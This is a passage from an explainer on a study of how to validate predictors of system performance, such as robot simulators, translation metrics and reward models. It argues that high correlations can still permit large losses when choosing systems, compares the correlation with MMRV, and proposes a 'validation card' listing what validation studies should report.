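Predictor 1 ranks two systems in the wrong order on one of the three tasks. Their real success rates on that task differ by 20 points, so choosing systems by its predictions loses an average of 6.7 points per task. Predictor 2 has the same correlation but makes a 20-point mistake on every task, so its average loss is 20 points. Using the system with the best real average on every task would lose less, 16.7 points.

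Predictor 3 has by far the lowest correlation but orders the systems correctly on every task. However, its average score is highest for the system with the worst real average, so someone who used these averages to choose which system to deploy would lose 20 points.

### Why a high correlation allows large losses

A correlation depends on squared errors, and an error that changes a choice can be small when squared. Suppose the best system's success rate on a task is g higher than another system's. A predictor chooses the worse system only if it scores that system at least as high as the best one. The squared errors are smallest when both scores are halfway between the real success rates. Each score is then off by g/2, so the squared errors add up to g²/2.

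The correlation limits the total squared error. After fitting a straight line from scores to outcomes, which leaves the correlation r unchanged, the squared errors add up to a fraction 1 − r² of the outcomes' total squared deviation from their mean. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4, and the total squared deviation of the K × T outcomes is at most KT/4. A loss of g on every task is therefore possible only if

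T × g²/2 ≤ (1 − r²) × KT/4

which gives

g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2)

The same limit applies to the average loss when losses differ between tasks, because the same total loss requires less squared error when it is spread across more tasks. Losing 40 points on one task requires a squared error of at least 0.08, but losing 10 points on each of four tasks is possible with 0.02 in total.

With five systems, the formula limits the average loss to 69 points at a correlation of 0.9, 22 points at 0.99 and 7 points at 0.999. Limiting the loss to 5 points requires a correlation of about 0.9995. The guarantee weakens with more systems, because the correlation reflects errors over all K systems, while errors in the scores of only two can cause a wrong choice.

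Viola also derives a sharper version, in which a correlation of r can guarantee anything about routing among K systems only if 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. The exact threshold is slightly stricter, and at a correlation of 0.9 it allows at most 14 systems. With 15 or more, a predictor could have that correlation and still lose almost 100 points on average.

In an invented example, 20 systems attempt a set of tasks, half hard and half easy. On each hard task, one system always succeeds and the other 19 always fail. On each easy task, 19 always succeed and one always fails.

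| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rates | 1 for one system, 0 for 19 | 1 for 19 systems, 0 for one |
| Predicted | 0.5 for the successful system and one failing system, 0 for the rest | 0.95 for all 20 |

The correlation over all results is 0.92, mainly because the predictor distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. But on every task, a failing system ties for the top score. If the tie-break favors the failing system, or its score is slightly higher, the user chooses a system that always fails even though another always succeeds.

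### Measuring the size of wrong rankings

Robot researchers often report another statistic next to the correlation. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2024) introduced it for SIMPLER, a simulator for testing the programs that control robot arms. Li, Hsu and colleagues wanted a program that does better than another in reality to do better in SIMPLER too, so that developers could use the simulator to guide their work. They did not try to reproduce every real run.

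Li and colleagues found the Pearson correlation inadequate for this purpose. It is lower when the relationship is not a straight line, even if the simulator ranks the programs correctly, and noise can change it a lot when the programs are about equally good. A rank correlation avoids the first problem, but swapping two nearly equal programs lowers it as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

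Their alternative is the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). Each system's value is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any system that the predictor ranks on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values, so a perfect score is 0. Viola applies it to each task separately and averages over all systems and tasks.

Predictor 1 in the example has one swapped pair with a real difference of 0.2. Both systems in the pair get a value of 0.2 and the other seven get 0, so the MMRV is 0.4/9, or 0.044. Predictor 2 has three such pairs and an MMRV of 1.2/9, or 0.133.

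If the predictor has a single top-scoring system on every task, routing regret cannot exceed K × MMRV/2. If it chooses a system that is g worse than the best, it has put those two systems in the wrong order, so both have values of at least g. The K values for that task then average at least 2g/K, so g is at most K/2 times their average. If systems tie for the top score, the limit doubles to K × MMRV. For Predictors 1 and 2, the limits are 6.7 and 20 points, equal to their actual routing regret.

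The correlation's guarantee also improves more slowly than the MMRV's as predictors get better. Viola simulated predictors with random errors on nine tables of real results. On average, each halving of the errors cut the actual regret by a factor of 3.2, the MMRV's limit on regret by a factor of 2.8, and the correlation's limit by a factor of only 1.75.

### What published correlations guarantee

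Viola collected 51 correlations from 11 papers that validate simulators or other predictors of robot performance. None of them guarantees that routing based on the predictions will come within five points of the best choice. The highest correlation, 0.995 over five systems on one task, still allows a loss of 14.4 points, and 13 of the 51 provide no guarantee. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is reported in 48 cases and guarantees a result within five points of the best choice in 7 of them.

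The paper also audits four larger collections of results on translation metrics, small models used to choose training data for larger ones, reward models, and quick tests of neural network designs. For 766 of 798 correlations, the value alone guarantees nothing about a decision.

Some well-known validations look much weaker by this standard. BLEU's correlation of 0.99 over five systems allows a loss of about a fifth of the human rating scale. AlpacaEval's rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, over 38 chatbots, guarantees nothing. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight robot control programs. With eight programs, that correlation rules out only losses above 30% of the leaderboard's scale.

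A predictor can lead to good choices even when its correlation guarantees little. With 15,625 network designs to choose from, none of the 13 quick tests had a correlation that guaranteed anything about the choice. Yet choosing with the best test lost only 2 points, and choosing with the median test lost 5.4. The guarantee has to hold for every set of scores that would give the published correlation, including many that no real predictor would produce.

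To find out which statistics are useful in practice, Viola compared them with the regret that predictors caused. The table gives Kendall's τ for routing, where 1 would mean that a better value of the statistic always went with a smaller loss. Pairwise accuracy here compares systems within each task.

| Predictors | Overall correlation | MMRV | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation metrics | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
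| Small models for choosing training data | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Reward models choosing among 32 answers | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The overall correlation is last in every row, but it still contains information about which predictor to use. For the tests of network designs, it did better than the MMRV (0.35 against −0.04). Researchers use those tests to make a shortlist, and a statistic that directly scored a shortlist of 100 designs reached 0.79.

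### Choosing one system for every task

For deployment, the advantage goes to statistics that compare results across tasks. Viola proves that a statistic based only on the order of systems within each task cannot, from its value alone, certify which system to deploy. This is true even if the value is perfect. Here is an invented example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, real success rate | 90% | 30% | 60% |
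| System B, real success rate | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| System A, predicted | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| System B, predicted | 10% | 60% | 35% |

The predictor correctly ranks A above B on Task 1 and B above A on Task 2, so its MMRV is 0 and its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But it overestimates A's small advantage on Task 1 and underestimates B's large advantage on Task 2. A user who deployed the system with the higher predicted average would choose A and lose 15 points. Of the three metrics, only the overall correlation, −0.27, indicates a problem.

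WorldGym, a video model that predicts what a robot's camera would see, shows the same contrast with real data. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, describe an early version, in which a control program chooses actions, the model generates the resulting video, and a language model that can read images decides whether the robot succeeded. WorldGym's published validation covers three control programs and 17 tasks, with a correlation of 0.785 and an MMRV of 0.048. Given the table of real success rates, Viola calculates the largest losses that each statistic leaves open:

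| Decision | Limit from the correlation | Limit from the MMRV | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 44.7 points | 7.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Deployment | 0 points | at least 52.1 points | 0 points |

The best program's real average was so far ahead that a predictor could not have preferred another program without making large errors on many tasks, and those errors would have pushed the correlation below 0.785. The MMRV cannot rule out preferring the wrong program, because a predictor can rank the programs correctly on every task and still produce misleading averages.

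WorldGym is an unusually favourable case for the correlation. Among 11 validations with complete tables, the correlation guaranteed deployment within five points in only two and guaranteed routing in none. On the translation data, the correlation between the systems' average scores and their average human ratings guaranteed deployment within five points in 115 of 702 cases, compared with 31 for the correlation over all results.

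The translation data also suggest that using one system everywhere is often better than routing, which means letting the metric choose a system for each type of text. Routing gave worse results than the single system with the best human ratings in 587 of the 702 cases, and better results in 86. This comparison favours the single system, since finding it required the human ratings, but a user who can afford those ratings may do better without routing.

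### New systems, new tasks and few trials

Once a team has real results for every system on every task, it no longer needs a predictor to choose among those systems on those tasks. It needs the predictor for new systems or tasks, where the guarantees don't automatically apply. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar control programs may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Quevedo and colleagues found a possible source of such errors in their model, which underestimated the success of actions like those in its training data and overestimated the success of unfamiliar ones. It still ranked the programs they tested correctly.

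Viola shows that a five-point guarantee extends to new tasks with 95% confidence if the published tasks are a large enough random sample. A sample of 120 tasks is enough if the published results rule out any regret, and 333 are enough if they allow up to two points of regret. The robot tables have at most 17 tasks, and researchers usually select them by hand. A 95% guarantee for a new system can be informative every time only if the study included at least 19 systems.

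Real data can be less adverse than these worst cases. Viola left out each translation system in turn and computed the correlation's guarantee from the rest. In about 99% of cases, the regret with the omitted system included stayed within that guarantee. For the next year's systems and texts, the correlation's looser guarantee covered the regret in 53 of 55 cases, while the MMRV's tighter guarantee covered it in only 39.

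Most robot studies also run too few real trials. WorldGym's validation used ten for each combination of program and task, and nine successes in ten trials are compatible with any true success rate from about 56% to almost 100%. Viola examined four robot experiments with 10 to 75 planned trials per combination. With a 95% interval around every success rate, even a perfect predictor could not guarantee routing within five points in any of them. One automatic scorer had chosen the best program on every task, but the guarantee would take about 1,000 trials per combination instead of the actual 50.

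### A validation card

No single number can track the regret of both routing and deployment, as Viola proves with four small tables. The paper therefore proposes a *validation card* that lists what a study should publish:

1. The real outcome and the predictor's score for every system on every task, the number of trials behind each outcome, and the actual regret of each decision.
2. If the full tables are unavailable, the MMRV, the number of systems, whether the predictor has a single top choice on every task, and each system's real and predicted averages. The study should also report the largest losses for readers who can choose only among some of the systems.
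3. The decision the validation is meant to support, and the systems and tasks it covers.

Losses when choosing among fewer systems matter because a predictor's mistakes may involve systems it does not rank first. Using SIMPLER to choose among six control programs on each task lost 1.7 points on average. With only two programs available on each task, the loss could reach 14.2 points, depending on the pair.

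On the card, a correlation may appear only alongside other figures, with a note of whether it was computed overall or within each task. A correlation can also be computed within each program. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats WorldGym's test with five video models and reports correlations over all 51 combinations of program and task, as well as within each program across its 17 tasks. A within-program correlation measures how well the video model predicts which tasks are hard for that program. Routing requires comparing programs on the same task, so a high within-program correlation would not show that the model can route well.

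Of the 52 robot validations that Viola collected, 48 report the MMRV, but none of the sources fully states which decision the validation is for.

A team can also use a predictor to make a shortlist and test only those systems for real. If the published success rates were exact, this would save between 21% and 100% of the real robot trials in seven of eight validations, and none in the eighth. Real tests can correct the predictor's ranking of the shortlisted systems, but the team would still miss any good system that the predictor left out.
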